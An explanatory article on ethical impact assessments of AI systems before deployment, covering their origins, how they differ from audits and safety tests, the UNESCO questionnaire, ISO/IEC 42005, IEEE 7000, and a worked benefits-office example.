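# Ethical impact assessment of AI systems before deployment

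## What is an ethical impact assessment, and how does it differ from an audit or a safety test?

In an ethical impact assessment, a company, public agency or research team systematically examines how an AI system may affect people, society and the environment, and judges the expected effects against stated ethical principles. They do this before putting the system to use, usually by working through a long set of questions, and ideally with help from people the system will affect. They record the harms and benefits they expect and the changes they plan to make.

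Ethical impact assessment belongs to an older and larger family of impact assessments. *General information*, from the International Association for Impact Assessment, the field's professional body, gives the usual definition of impact assessment as a structured way of considering what a proposed action would mean for people and their environment "while there is still an opportunity to modify" the proposal or, if necessary, abandon it. (Some policy analysts use the same term for checking afterwards whether a policy achieved its aim.) The option to abandon the proposal matters because an organisation that has already signed the contract can still carry out an assessment, but has little left to decide. David Wright, a consultant who drew up an early version of the method, argues in *A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology* (2010) that an organisation that will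 go ahead whatever the assessors find should at least admit it and accept the damage to its credibility.

*What is impact assessment*, an introductory text, uses "impact" in a narrower sense than ordinary speech does, to mean the difference between the future with an action and the future without it. Suppose a city benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year, one in ten of which contains an error, and has staff to check 1,000 by hand. If they pick claims at random, they find about 100 errors and delay about 900 correct claims. If they instead use a tool that ranks claims by the chance of an error and check the top 1,000, they find 300 errors. They still delay 700 correct claims, but the tool's impact is about 200 more errors found and 200 fewer correct claims delayed than with random checks, which looks like pure gain.

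If 2,000 of the claimants have irregular earnings, and 600 of the 1,000 checks are on them, their chance of being checked rises from 10% under random selection to 30%, while everyone else's falls to 5%. If the office stops payments during checks, most of the people waiting for money will be from a group that probably has few savings.

Whether that is acceptable is an ethical question, which no count can settle. *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (2017), an agreement published by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an ethical impact as one that affects rights and responsibilities, benefits and harms, justice and fairness, well-being or the social good. This covers nearly any effect worth mentioning, so the word "ethical" mainly adds a duty to judge effects rather than a new class of them. In one of the agreement's examples, robots replace workers in the service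 sector. The job losses are an economic forecast, and the ethical part of the work is to ask how they would affect well-being or justice. Wright, drawing on earlier writers on technology assessment, argued that such judgements are unavoidable, since even an early warning presupposes a view of what is undesirable. An ethical assessment at least records that view so that others can dispute it.

Four terms recur in this subject. The **provider** develops an AI system and puts it on the market (here, the software firm). The **deployer** uses it in its own work (the benefits office). **Affected people** are all those whom the system's outputs or operation may affect, whether or not they use it. Here they include claimants, their children, and the caseworkers who must defend the ranking to angry callers. A **mitigation** is a measure meant to prevent, reduce or make up for a harm. The office could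 keep paying during checks, pick half of the claims at random, or compensate people whom it kept waiting needlessly.

One organisation rarely knows everything about the system. The provider knows how the tool works but may not know that the office suspends payments, while the deployer knows this but may not understand the tool. The *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, is a questionnaire for officials who buy AI systems. It allows for this gap by having buyers answer the questions they can and put the rest to the provider, for instance in the tender documents.

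### Where the method came from

Impact assessment began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which required federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before taking a proposed action. Opinions have differed ever since on how well this worked. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, concede that the statements have not solved environmental degradation, but credit them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, cite a classic study of how the same process helps development projects go ahead. Both could be true, and the same disagreement now exists over impact assessments of AI.

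Later forms of impact assessment covered a wider range of effects. Social impact assessment expanded the meaning of "environment" from air, water and wildlife to include culture and livelihoods. Privacy impact assessment applied the idea to information systems, and in Canada and the United Kingdom it consisted of questions for the project's managers. Human rights impact assessment took its standards from international law and spread to private companies. Watkins and colleagues note that Facebook and Google have commissioned such assessments of their platforms and products.

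Wright's framework, published online in 2010 and in print in 2011, was the first to offer a full procedure under the name "ethical impact assessment". He took four principles from medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice), added privacy and data protection, and turned each into questions for the developer or policy-maker to discuss with the people concerned. He preferred questions to rules because the right answer depends on context. For example, electronic tags for people with early dementia who wander from a care home may spare them from being locked in, but also put them under constant surveillance. A resident may object to the tag in a lucid moment while their adult children insist on it.

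The 2017 European agreement CWA 17145 turned this into a common procedure with fixed definitions. Wright helped draft it, along with universities, a human rights foundation and the Danish Board of Technology. The procedure covers all kinds of research and innovation, from synthetic biology to software, and begins with a short screening questionnaire so that harmless projects can skip the rest. It is not an official European standard.

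In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, published a proposal by Reisman and colleagues for algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs), which assess systems that make or support decisions. Their proposal covered public agencies and gave outsiders a formal role. An agency would disclose a planned system before acquiring it, take public comments, and later let independent researchers examine the system in use. People could challenge an inadequate assessment. Reisman and colleagues wanted this process to apply to every system, however the agency obtained it. They had in mind New Orleans, where the company Palantir had given the police its analytics platform free of charge, which made the platform less visible to the city council. After the arrangement became public, the mayor's office declined to renew the contract.

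The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), which first took effect on 1 April 2019, still requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before an automated decision system goes into production, and to publish the final results. According to the May 2026 version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments should fill in the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, to check that their answers describe the system they built.

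In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence that names ethical impact assessment as a task for governments. Under the Recommendation, assessments should cover human rights, labour rights and ecosystems, and make it easier for citizens to take part. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) found 38 practical guides that were already available by the late summer of 2021, ranging from short blog posts and spreadsheets to elaborate manuals. They saw some convergence but no full agreement on content or structure, so a reader can learn fairly little from the label alone about what an organisation has done.

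### Audits, safety tests and legal checks

Organisations examine AI systems in several other ways, and people often confuse these methods. The benefits office's ranking tool could go through all of those below.

| Examination | Who does it, and when | What they would want to know about the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation (including most safety tests) | Developers or outside testers, mostly before release | How often do the top-ranked claims really contain errors, and does accuracy differ between groups of claimants? |
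| Conformity assessment | The provider, sometimes with an outside certifying body, before sale | Does the tool meet each requirement that the law or a standard sets for such products? |
| Data protection impact assessment | The organisation that decides how to use the personal data, before it starts | What risks does this use of claimants' data create for them, and does the office need all of it? |
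| Audit | An examiner, ideally independent, usually once the tool is in use | Does the tool do what the firm and the office claim, and does it meet the agreed standard? |
| Ethical impact assessment | The provider or the deployer, before commitment | Given what it would do to claimants, should the office use the tool at all, and on what terms? |

In a model evaluation, testers give the system tasks and score its output. The ranking tool would do well, finding 300 errors per 1,000 checks, against 100 by chance. That score would be correct, but it would not reflect the households whose rent is late. *Assembling Accountability*, a study by the New York research institute Data & Society, calls this the "specification dilemma", meaning that a system can cause as much harm when it works exactly as its makers specified as when it fails. With facial recognition, for example, a false match can put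 an innocent person in a cell, and accurate matching can frighten people away from a demonstration. Technical performance figures reveal only the harm caused by failure. Assessors still need them, because without measurements such as the rise from 10% to 30% among claimants with irregular earnings, they would be guessing.

In a conformity assessment, the provider shows that a product meets a fixed list of requirements. The EU AI Act uses this procedure for systems it classes as high-risk, with requirements covering areas such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The assessment is limited by what the provider can know about how customers will use the product. The same certified tool may do little damage in an office that keeps paying people during a check and a lot in one that stops, and the provider may have completed the assessment before either office became a customer.

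The data protection impact assessment is the procedure most similar to an ethical impact assessment. EU law requires it before high-risk processing of personal data, and because it concerns risks to people's rights and freedoms, a thorough one can address many of the same issues. The two differ in scope and openness. A data protection assessment starts from the processing of personal data, so it can easily miss questions such as whether caseworkers will stop trusting their own judgement. Reisman and colleagues also objected that organisations do not share these assessments with the public and that the procedure has no built-in review by outside researchers. Wright thought there might be a case for merging privacy and ethical assessments and called for more research on the idea, but noted that ethical assessments cover issues beyond privacy.

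Impact assessments are most often confused with audits. An assessment usually comes before deployment and an audit after it, but there are exceptions. Watkins and colleagues found that most impact assessments precede development, but some take place afterwards to investigate what went wrong. A more reliable difference is that an auditor starts with a claim or a standard and checks the system against it. Watkins and colleagues also cite a remark by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK that algorithm auditing has a narrower purpose and better-developed methods than impact assessment.

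Assessors must first decide what to measure, and they can choose badly. Data & Society uses "impact" to mean something an institution has chosen to measure as a stand-in for a harm. In a hiring system, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly loses the chance of a job. The benefits office could accurately record how many correct claims it delays, see that number fall from 900 in every 1,000 checks to 700, and never learn that some of those 700 claimants lost their homes. An audit using the same measure would also miss the mistake.

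"Audit" is also confusing because it can mean a check on the assessment itself. Wright wanted an independent evaluator to review the assessment process and publish the findings, and an audit of how far the organisation had carried out the recommendations. CEN made review and audit the last of its six steps. An outside assessor checks, among other things, whether the team delivered the reports and consultations it had promised, but a team can pass that check even if its tool still gives the wrong people low priority.

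## What are the steps of an assessment?

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* is a convenient example because it covers the whole process and is free to download. UNESCO wrote it for procurement officers, who buy goods and services for public bodies, because purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms reach sensitive public services. Buyers also have leverage before they sign, since they can compare bidders, demand information and write conditions into the contract. Companies that build their own systems can use the same questions.

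The questionnaire has two parts. The first has four scoping sections, in which the team describes the project and states whether it should continue. The second has seven sections, which cover the principles of the 2021 Recommendation one by one. *Towards Trusted AI*, by Wirth, Maftei and colleagues, counts about 160 questions in all.

### Scoping the project

The team begins by describing the system, the problem it should solve and how far the project has got. It records the sector, the scale (a pilot or a wide rollout) and the users' competence, and notes whether users can opt out of the system's output, challenge it or reverse it. In the benefits office, the users are the caseworkers, who can ignore the ranking. Claimants can't, and a team that answered the opt-out question only for users might not notice this until much later.

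The team also lists what it relies on but did not build, along with the risk each item poses. The form's example is a pre-trained language component that reproduces biases from its training data, which the project cannot correct.

The team next screens the system for proportionality, the requirement that a measure pursue a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for achieving it, and impose no greater burden than the aim justifies. The team has to defend using AI at all. UNESCO asks, "Has careful consideration been given to non-algorithmic options", and if so, why the team prefers AI. The team must also explain why it did not choose a simpler kind of AI. These questions are difficult for the benefits office because a clearer claim form might prevent more errors than the ranking tool finds, and a one-line rule, such as checking every claim whose reported income has changed, might find nearly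 as many.

The Recommendation rules out using AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their general conduct and treats them accordingly. Buyers must also answer the question "Could the system be adapted for social scoring by other actors?" The benefits office doesn't plan to do social scoring, but if its tool gives every household a reliability score, the housing department may well want to see those scores. The Recommendation also requires a human to make the final decision where effects would be hard to reverse or where lives are at stake.

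A team should settle all this before it continues, but UNESCO leaves the judgement to the project team, which presumably wants the project to go ahead.

The third scoping section covers governance. The team names the person with final authority over the system and maps who is responsible for what, including outside firms. Team members then use a worksheet from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to consider how their own backgrounds might limit the harms and the people they think of.

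Finally, the team plans how to involve stakeholders. It lists the groups that the system is most likely to affect, and considers who needs the system most and who "has the least power to influence the development of this tool". It also records why, how and when it is consulting people, and how much their views will influence the result. UNESCO's examples of reasons to consult are to make sure that the team has found every adverse impact and to increase the community's trust in the system. Recording how much influence people will have probably matters most, because a team could try to increase trust when the design is already fixed.

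### Working through the principles

The seven sections of the second part cover:

- how safe and secure the system is
- whether it treats different groups of people fairly
- how sustainable it is
- how it protects people's privacy and their data
- how humans oversee it
- how open the organisation is about it, and who is accountable
- how well the public understands such technology

All seven begin with a short explanation, followed by questions about safeguards, a table for positive impacts and another for negative ones.

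The safeguard questions concern what the team has done. Under security, for instance, the team describes how it protects the training data from tampering and how it would know if that protection had failed. Under fairness, it reports whether accuracy differs between groups, including groups that combine several characteristics, and which technical definition of fairness it has adopted. Under oversight, it explains who may override the system and how the team preserved the knowledge of the people who used to do the work. The accountability questions are the most administrative, and include how long the organisation takes to review a complaint or correct a decision, and what protection it gives to whistle-blowers.

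In the impact tables, the team records what may happen to people and the environment. The benefits office might write under fairness that people with irregular earnings will face checks three times as often as before, and will wait for their money while the checks are done. It would rate how serious and likely this is, list who would suffer and for how long, and judge how much its existing safeguards reduce the problem. Then it would add any further mitigation needed.

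In the last column of the negative table, the team states which extreme cases would make it stop the system at once, which lesser cases it would investigate, and how long it would take to put things right. For example, the office might commit to switching off the ranking if any group's chance of a check rose above 20%. It is useful to write this down before launch, because afterwards the office will have reorganised its staff around the tool and will have reasons to accept 30%.

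UNESCO wants teams to consult potentially affected people when filling in these tables. It also warns that the headings overlap. A late payment caused by a bad ranking could go under fairness, oversight or accountability. If different colleagues fill in the sections, they may each enter it, or each assume that someone else has.

The principles are also not listed in the order in which engineers work. Wirth and colleagues, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, therefore regrouped the questions into five phases: system design, data management, model development, monitoring, and a final phase on human oversight and social effects. They recommend selecting only the questions relevant to each project, since a useful report does not require all 160 answers. This saves a lot of work, but whoever selects the questions can also leave out the uncomfortable ones.

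### Who answers, and when

UNESCO gives two examples of how a buyer and supplier might divide the questions. In one, a public body wants to buy a system but does not own the data behind it or yet know what the system will look like. The buyer can describe the project (except for what the project depends on), carry out the proportionality screening and fill in parts of the governance section. It sends most of the other questions to bidders or leaves them until it has chosen a supplier.

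In the other case, the buyer is commissioning an image-recognition system based on its own pictures and has already consulted the people concerned. The buyer can therefore also complete the stakeholder plan, some of the questions on data bias and most of the privacy section.

The division depends mainly on who holds the data and how far the project has progressed, and buyers are free to adapt it. They can also use bidders' answers as a criterion in the tender. This gives firms a reason to reply in detail, but also to make their product look good, so detailed answers are less useful than they seem if the buyer cannot check them.

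The team should start the questionnaire while designing the project, use it again during the purchase, and return to it regularly once the system is running. The effort should be proportionate to the project's scale, urgency and expected effects. UNESCO encourages governments to publish the completed form.

### How alike are the frameworks?

The best evidence on the steps of an assessment is a 2023 review by Stahl and colleagues. They searched four academic databases, checked the top 50 results from each of three web search engines, followed up references, and wrote to 242 organisations and eight mailing lists. By 9 September 2021 they had 181 documents. They discarded about three-quarters, mostly because the documents described using AI to assess something else, such as environmental effects, or discussed AI impact assessments without explaining how to do one. They excluded five of the remaining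 43 after closer reading. The final 38 came from universities (16), public bodies (9), civil society (5), companies and industry groups (5), and standards or professional bodies (3).

The reviewers then sorted passages from the 38 documents under headings such as purpose, issues, timeframe and process, adding sub-headings as they went, and ended with 3,975 coded passages. To check that they applied the headings consistently, the lead coder and the other team members first coded two well-known documents. Their agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.79 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but they then divided the documents among themselves. They also counted passages rather than documents, so a long manual affects the totals more than a short checklist does, and they caution against reading much into those totals.

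The procedures differ greatly in structure and detail, but many of the frameworks share the same basic elements. The assessor typically describes the system and its purpose, works through a questionnaire or checklist, involves stakeholders, chooses mitigations and repeats the exercise as the system changes. The frameworks are alike partly because Stahl and colleagues included only documents that contained a usable process. It is more informative that many frameworks involve stakeholders and repeat the assessment, since a framework could have qualified without doing either.

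The frameworks covered a broad range of issues, most often human rights. About half referred to legal obligations, usually under EU data protection law. Few covered environmental effects, jobs came up only once or twice, and only one framework distinguished between short-, medium- and long-term risks. Most relied on describing the benefits of an assessment, and the reviewers found little about penalties for not doing one. UNESCO's tool, though still voluntary, has since filled two of these gaps with a full section on sustainability and a timescale for every impact, from short-term to intergenerational.

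From the 38 frameworks, Stahl and colleagues derived a baseline process, which an organisation can follow or an outsider can use as a yardstick:

1. When someone plans to build or use an AI system, decide who is responsible for the system and who for the assessment.
2. Describe the system, its purpose and its intended benefits.
3. Ask whether it is likely to have social effects. If not, stop.
4. Identify the groups it may affect and people who can legitimately speak for them, and consult them from then on.
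5. Look for an existing assessment method that suits the technology.
6. List the likely issues and choose a way to measure each.
7. Connect the assessment to existing routines, such as risk management.
8. Collect and analyse data on the issues, and keep a log.
9. Choose mitigations and write an action plan.
10. Decide how much to publish, and publish it.
11. Monitor the system until its withdrawal, and go back to the relevant step if the technology, the law or the observed effects change.

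The order is not strict, and a team may skip or add steps. But the exit at step 3 looks risky. The reviewers intend it for projects that only improve an existing process and have no new social consequences. The benefits office could easily describe its tool that way, since it already checks 1,000 claims a year and the tool would only change which ones. It could then leave the process before speaking to any claimants. Detailed mitigation also often has to wait until the consequences are clearer, as the reviewers acknowledge, so some of steps 8 and 9 will happen after launch, when changes cost more.

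### What has appeared since 2021

The sample is now more than five years old. In an update to October 2022, Stahl and colleagues noted new work by the Council of Europe and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and saw more detailed templates and more emphasis on human rights. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) lists further templates from Microsoft, Fujitsu and the Ada Lovelace Institute, all from 2022. Assessments of fundamental rights have also become more numerous. The bibliography of *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) includes a comparison of ten methods for assessing fundamental rights alone. *Impact Matters!* (2026) adds a way to evaluate AI projects for sustainability and the public interest.

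It is less clear how much of this practitioners use. In interviews for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), two practitioners named the published questionnaire they had used to assess effects on fundamental rights, while three others named no method. Another described red and blue teams, in which one group probes a system for weaknesses and the other defends it.

The most important new guide is probably *AI system impact assessment* (2025), usually known by its number, 42005. It is published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which set technical standards that companies around the world follow. They intend it for organisations of any size or type that develop, provide or use AI systems. It costs 181 Swiss francs in the IEC's shop.

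ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so an organisation cannot be certified for following it. It can be certified under a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI in general, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), 42001 requires an impact assessment where a system could strongly affect individuals, groups or society. Certification under 42001 therefore implies that the organisation has some procedure for assessing impacts, but not that it uses the one in 42005.

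### Where the international standard differs

techUK, a British trade association, counts eleven stages in the standard's process, from documenting the procedure to monitoring and review. A separate part covers what to record about each system. The table below sets both parts beside the UN questionnaire.

| Step | UNESCO (2023) | ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | The team starts with a single project | The organisation first documents a standing process and links it to its other procedures |
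| Describing the system | Aim, users, sector, scale, dependencies | Similar, with more on data, algorithms, models, languages and unintended uses |
| Screening | Two uses excluded; the team justifies using AI | The organisation sets its own thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses |
| Responsibilities | Who decides, who does what, and how diverse the team is | Who does what, across the organisation |
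| Affected people | A plan for involving them, before the main questions | A record of those directly affected and of other interested parties |
| Finding impacts | Safeguard questions and impact tables for each group of principles | Benefits and harms, system failures, foreseeable misuse |
| Mitigation | In the impact tables, with conditions for stopping | Measures to address harms and benefits |
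| Approval | No separate step | A formal approval process |
| Reporting | Publication encouraged | Internal reporting, and external where appropriate |
| Repetition | At regular intervals after launch | Monitoring, periodic review, and reassessment after significant changes |

Much of the difference comes from the intended reader. A town council that buys one system needs a form to fill in, while a company with 200 systems needs a way to decide which ones to assess in full. The ISO/IEC standard therefore provides for triage, a quick sorting by risk. It also includes an annex on coordinating the assessment with privacy, human rights, environmental and other assessments, so that staff don't answer the same question several times.

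The screening step differs more fundamentally. The Recommendation treats social scoring as unacceptable whoever proposes it, while the standard lets each organisation set its own limits. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the organisation should base these limits on the law, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art, and document what happens when a project crosses one. This makes the standard usable in countries with very different laws, but a careless organisation can set limits so loose that no project ever reaches them. The standard's table of contents also has no heading for alternatives to AI, so the benefits office could apparently complete every clause without explaining why it didn't redesign the claim form instead.

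The standard is stronger on approval, though. According to CMS, it requires an organisation to specify who signs off an assessment and when the assessment needs outside validation. The UN questionnaire only requires the team to name whoever holds final authority over the project, and that person does not have to sign the completed form.

### What practitioners asked for

We learn little from either document about what it is like to fill one in. Shortly before the standard appeared, Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs looked into this by designing a report template with its likely users. Two compliance experts first helped them sort extracts from the EU AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and ISO/IEC 42001. They then took drafts to 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts in half-hour sessions, revised the template after each batch, and stopped at the fifth version, when no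 important new problems were emerging.

This work produced four requirements for the template. It should contain the minimum information that the three frameworks require, cover every component of a system and its wider effects, suit different uses, and make sense to people in different jobs. The final version has five sections, which cover the system's use and the teams behind it, risks, mitigations, benefits, and governance.

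Practitioners had trouble imagining effects on anyone other than direct users, and the categories in the regulations (individuals, groups, organisations, society) did not help them much. The researchers therefore grouped risks by where they arise: in the technology itself, in people's interaction with it, or in society at large. They also wrote 32 statements for teams to respond to, so that no team would have to start from scratch.

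The researchers tested the template by filling it in for an app that supports meetings. They showed the resulting report to eight practitioners and five compliance experts, along with a plainer report whose structure they took from the review by Stahl and colleagues. Participants rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope, and found both equally easy to use. I would not put much weight on the higher ratings, because the plainer report left out the benefits, so it was bound to look less complete, and thirteen people is a small group. The researchers also did not recruit anyone to represent the people on whom such systems are used.

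The participants wanted expert guidance and a procedure that fitted into existing product development instead of adding another burden. Some wanted to use the template while designing a system, well before the compliance check. One compliance expert wanted teams to redo the report whenever social conditions change, citing a national system for estimating jobseekers' prospects that became unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic.

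Six of the participants asked for software that would fill in the report for them. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) outlines one such tool for fundamental rights assessments. It would draw on an organisation's existing data protection assessment, which could spare teams a lot of copying, and help the user link each possible consequence to the right it might affect. But Stahl and colleagues concluded that the main use of these assessments is to make people reflect on a system and discuss it, and a team that mostly approves pre-written answers will probably do less of both.

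## What do ethics, law, engineering and social science each contribute?

A single entry in an impact table can draw on five disciplines, as in the benefits office's entry about extra checks and late payments for people with irregular earnings. A philosopher would ask whether this treatment is wrong, and why. A human rights lawyer would look for the right at stake and who has to protect it. A safety engineer would trace the delay to its cause, a social scientist would observe how caseworkers use the ranking, and an environmental assessor would ask about the hardware's effects from manufacture to disposal. Hardly any team has all five specialists, so the designers of assessment frameworks turn the specialists' questions into forms that others can fill in, and usually lose something in the process.

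### Principles and the theories behind them

Moral philosophers supply the standards. Many frameworks take theirs from medicine, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published four principles in 1979. This followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. *P4AI* defines the four principles as respect for autonomy (letting people decide for themselves, without coercion), beneficence (preventing harm and acting for others' good), non-maleficence (not causing harm) and justice (sharing risks, costs and benefits fairly).

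Mittelstadt (2019) reports in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI by 2019, and that many had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics. The European Commission's expert group kept autonomy, the prevention of harm and fairness, but replaced doing good with "explicability", roughly that people should be able to understand how a system works and what it is for. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) complain in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* that such lists help people avoid harm but give no grounds for calling a system good.

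A principle as broad as "avoid harm" gives very little guidance by itself. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) describes the two ways ethicists apply principles to cases. They specify a principle by narrowing it to fit the situation, and they balance it against other principles that conflict with it. The benefits office could specify "avoid harm" as "do not stop a payment until a caseworker has found an actual error". An outsider could then check whether the office follows that rule.

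The principles draw on theories about what makes an action right. A utilitarian judges by consequences, and would start with the 200 extra errors found and the 200 fewer correct claims delayed. Someone who thinks in terms of duties, as Kant did, might object that, however good the totals look, the office treats a careful claimant as a suspect because other people with irregular earnings make mistakes. Virtue ethicists, following Aristotle, care about character, and might worry that caseworkers will lose the habit of judging claims for themselves. Followers of the capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, look at what people are able to do and be, so they would consider the same delay worse for a family with no savings. A team that counts only errors and delays in its impact table has in effect adopted a crude utilitarianism, even if it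 has never heard of these theories.

### Rights, hazards and institutions

Human rights lawyers bring a list of interests that states have already agreed to protect, and an account of who owes what to whom. Claimants have a right to social security, and the state owes it to them even if a private firm built the tool. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), the firm should also respect human rights and help remedy any harm it causes. A legal right is more definite than an ethical principle, and in many countries claimants can go to court over it. But the list omits some interests, such as having caseworkers who keep their skills. The law also does not rank the rights in advance, as Leslie, Burr and colleagues acknowledge in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2021), a proposal they wrote at the Alan Turing Institute for the Council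 of Europe.

Assessors can also easily list rights without learning anything about the system. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, warns against assessments that name rights in general terms and propose measures without evidence that these would reduce the risk.

Safety engineers can show how a property of a system leads to harm. Suppose a tool gives high scores to fluctuating incomes. This property creates a hazard, because a correct claim can land at the top of the list in an office that stops payments during checks. The hazard leads to harm when a household misses its rent. The office or the firm can intervene at any stage, by retraining the model, continuing payments during checks or covering the rent. Mantelero makes a similar distinction in law. He argues that if a public body plans a chatbot to inform people about family law, the risk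 becomes real when the body designs that use, and it has to act then instead of waiting until someone relies on a wrong answer.

Engineers also use assurance cases, structured arguments that connect a claim, such as "this aircraft is safe", to the evidence for it. Leslie and colleagues adapt them to human rights, and *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) builds one around the four principles of medical ethics. A firm that says its tool is fair would have to justify that claim with arguments and evidence. It would still have to decide what "fair" means, and its evidence would be worth little if it misjudged how people would use the tool.

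A small exercise at the Vienna University of Economics and Business shows what social scientists contribute. Students analysed an indoor tracking system for a fashion shop with older customers. One group had read a standard list of values and named privacy as the most important issue. Another group skipped the list and talked to customers at the shop, who cared most about getting help quickly and minded the tracking less if they got it. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that lists can prime a team to see only what is on them. But the first group didn't visit the shop, so the second group's conversations there may explain the whole difference. Even so, the customers' priorities would have been hard to guess without talking to them.

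Social scientists also study how an institution behaves once it has the system. A large button for summoning staff in the shop's app would be useless unless the shop hired enough people to respond. If managers at the benefits office set a weekly target for errors found, caseworkers may follow the ranking even when they doubt it. UNESCO partly addresses this in its guidance, which advises teams judging how likely an impact is to consider the incentives of users and developers, the law, and how well users understand AI. It also advises them to think about people whom nobody expected the system to affect.

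Environmental assessors have long studied effects that begin before a project opens and continue after it closes. UNESCO likewise asks about raw materials, transport and manufacturing, then about electricity, and finally about what happens to the old hardware. It also asks whether the system encourages wasteful behaviour, as when self-driving cars draw people away from public transport. Environmental assessors also look for cumulative effects, which build up from many small ones. A family may be able to cope with the benefits office's checks alone, but struggle if the housing department and the tax authority also flag it in the same month. No single office would see the combined effect, so one project team would find it hard to answer a question about cumulative effects, even though the question is easy to put on a form.

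### What UNESCO borrowed

UNESCO calls the field "already rather crowded" and openly builds on other organisations' tools, which makes its questionnaire a useful example of how the disciplines fit together.

The table in which a team describes its system comes from a scheme for classifying AI systems that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2022. The benefits office would tick "compulsory social security" as part of its sector, pick a business function, and record whether the system serves a critical function. Officials can then compare systems across a whole government, and suppliers can answer in terms they already know. But the scheme sorts systems into general types and has no box for the local practice of stopping payments, on which this system's effects depend.

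The idea of severity comes from the UN Guiding Principles, which define it by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and how fully it can be remedied. This matters because a company's ordinary risk register tends to rate dangers to the company, while the Guiding Principles focus on the people harmed. They also prioritize the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable.

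UNESCO also considers ecosystems and other living things, which human rights law mostly leaves out, and rates benefits on a scale that matches the one for harms. Leslie and colleagues insist that human rights risks cannot be reduced to a calculation of costs and benefits. UNESCO does not tell teams to subtract harms from benefits, but a team that sees a "very high" benefit to taxpayers in one table and a "serious" harm to claimants in the next will be tempted to do so. A human rights lawyer would want a much stricter justification, based on proportionality, before accepting harm to one group for the benefit of another.

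The table of gravity levels, from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic", is adapted from the Turing Institute's proposal, in which Leslie and colleagues define every level as an impairment "in the exercise of fundamental rights and freedoms". They score each level from 1 to 4 and combine the score with the number of people affected and the likelihood of harm. They use the table only for a preliminary screening, in which the team assumes the worst case. The team later revisits the result with the people affected.

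UNESCO removed the scores, moved the table from the preliminary screening into the main assessment, and replaced the wording about rights with "harms and negative impacts", so that specific rights appear only at the top level. Dropping the scores was probably wise, because adding up rough grades can make a guess look like a measurement. The new wording also lets a team record damage to a wetland or a power grid, but the team no longer has to say whose right is affected. The benefits office would have to connect a late payment to a right, and so to someone who owes the claimant something, under the Turing version, but the UNESCO version lets it call the delay "temporary" without making that connection.

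### Two other ways of joining the disciplines

UNESCO starts from agreed principles and assesses how well a project meets them. Teams using IEEE 7000, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, start by finding out which values matter in their case. IEEE approved the standard in June 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted it the following year.

The team and a broad group of stakeholders begin with three questions, each based on a moral theory. They ask what good and bad effects the system would have if many people used it (utilitarianism), how it would change the character of the people affected over time (virtue ethics), and which personal principles it affects that team members think society should preserve (duty ethics). Where the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on that tradition. A "Value Lead", who knows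 some philosophy and some engineering, guides the process without taking sole responsibility for the ethics.

The team then groups the answers under core values and uses law and philosophy to add what stakeholders missed. People worried about a voice assistant may mention secret recordings but overlook half of what data protection law covers. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values, and the team turns each into requirements that someone can test. A privacy requirement might be that a layperson can understand a consent notice at once. Engineers then identify what could stop the system from meeting each requirement and design a control against it. A numbered register links every control to the value behind it, so an outsider can later see why a feature exists or why a promised feature is missing.

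This approach connects ethics and engineering more closely than UNESCO's does. It also depends on standard lists more than it appears to, because although the Value Lead keeps them out of the early conversations, those who rank the values must take existing law and ethical guidelines into account. In the fashion shop, Spiekermann and Winkler expect this would move privacy back up the ranking, perhaps above helpfulness.

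The evidence for the method is encouraging but thin. Across three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 ways the platform could violate a value and 63 ways it could promote one. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method detects ten times as many harms to values as ordinary development does. But Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and a long list of harms does not show that the product improved. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system and he would use it again. In a telemedicine case, the team started after management had fixed the purpose of the business, and management had limited interest in changing it.

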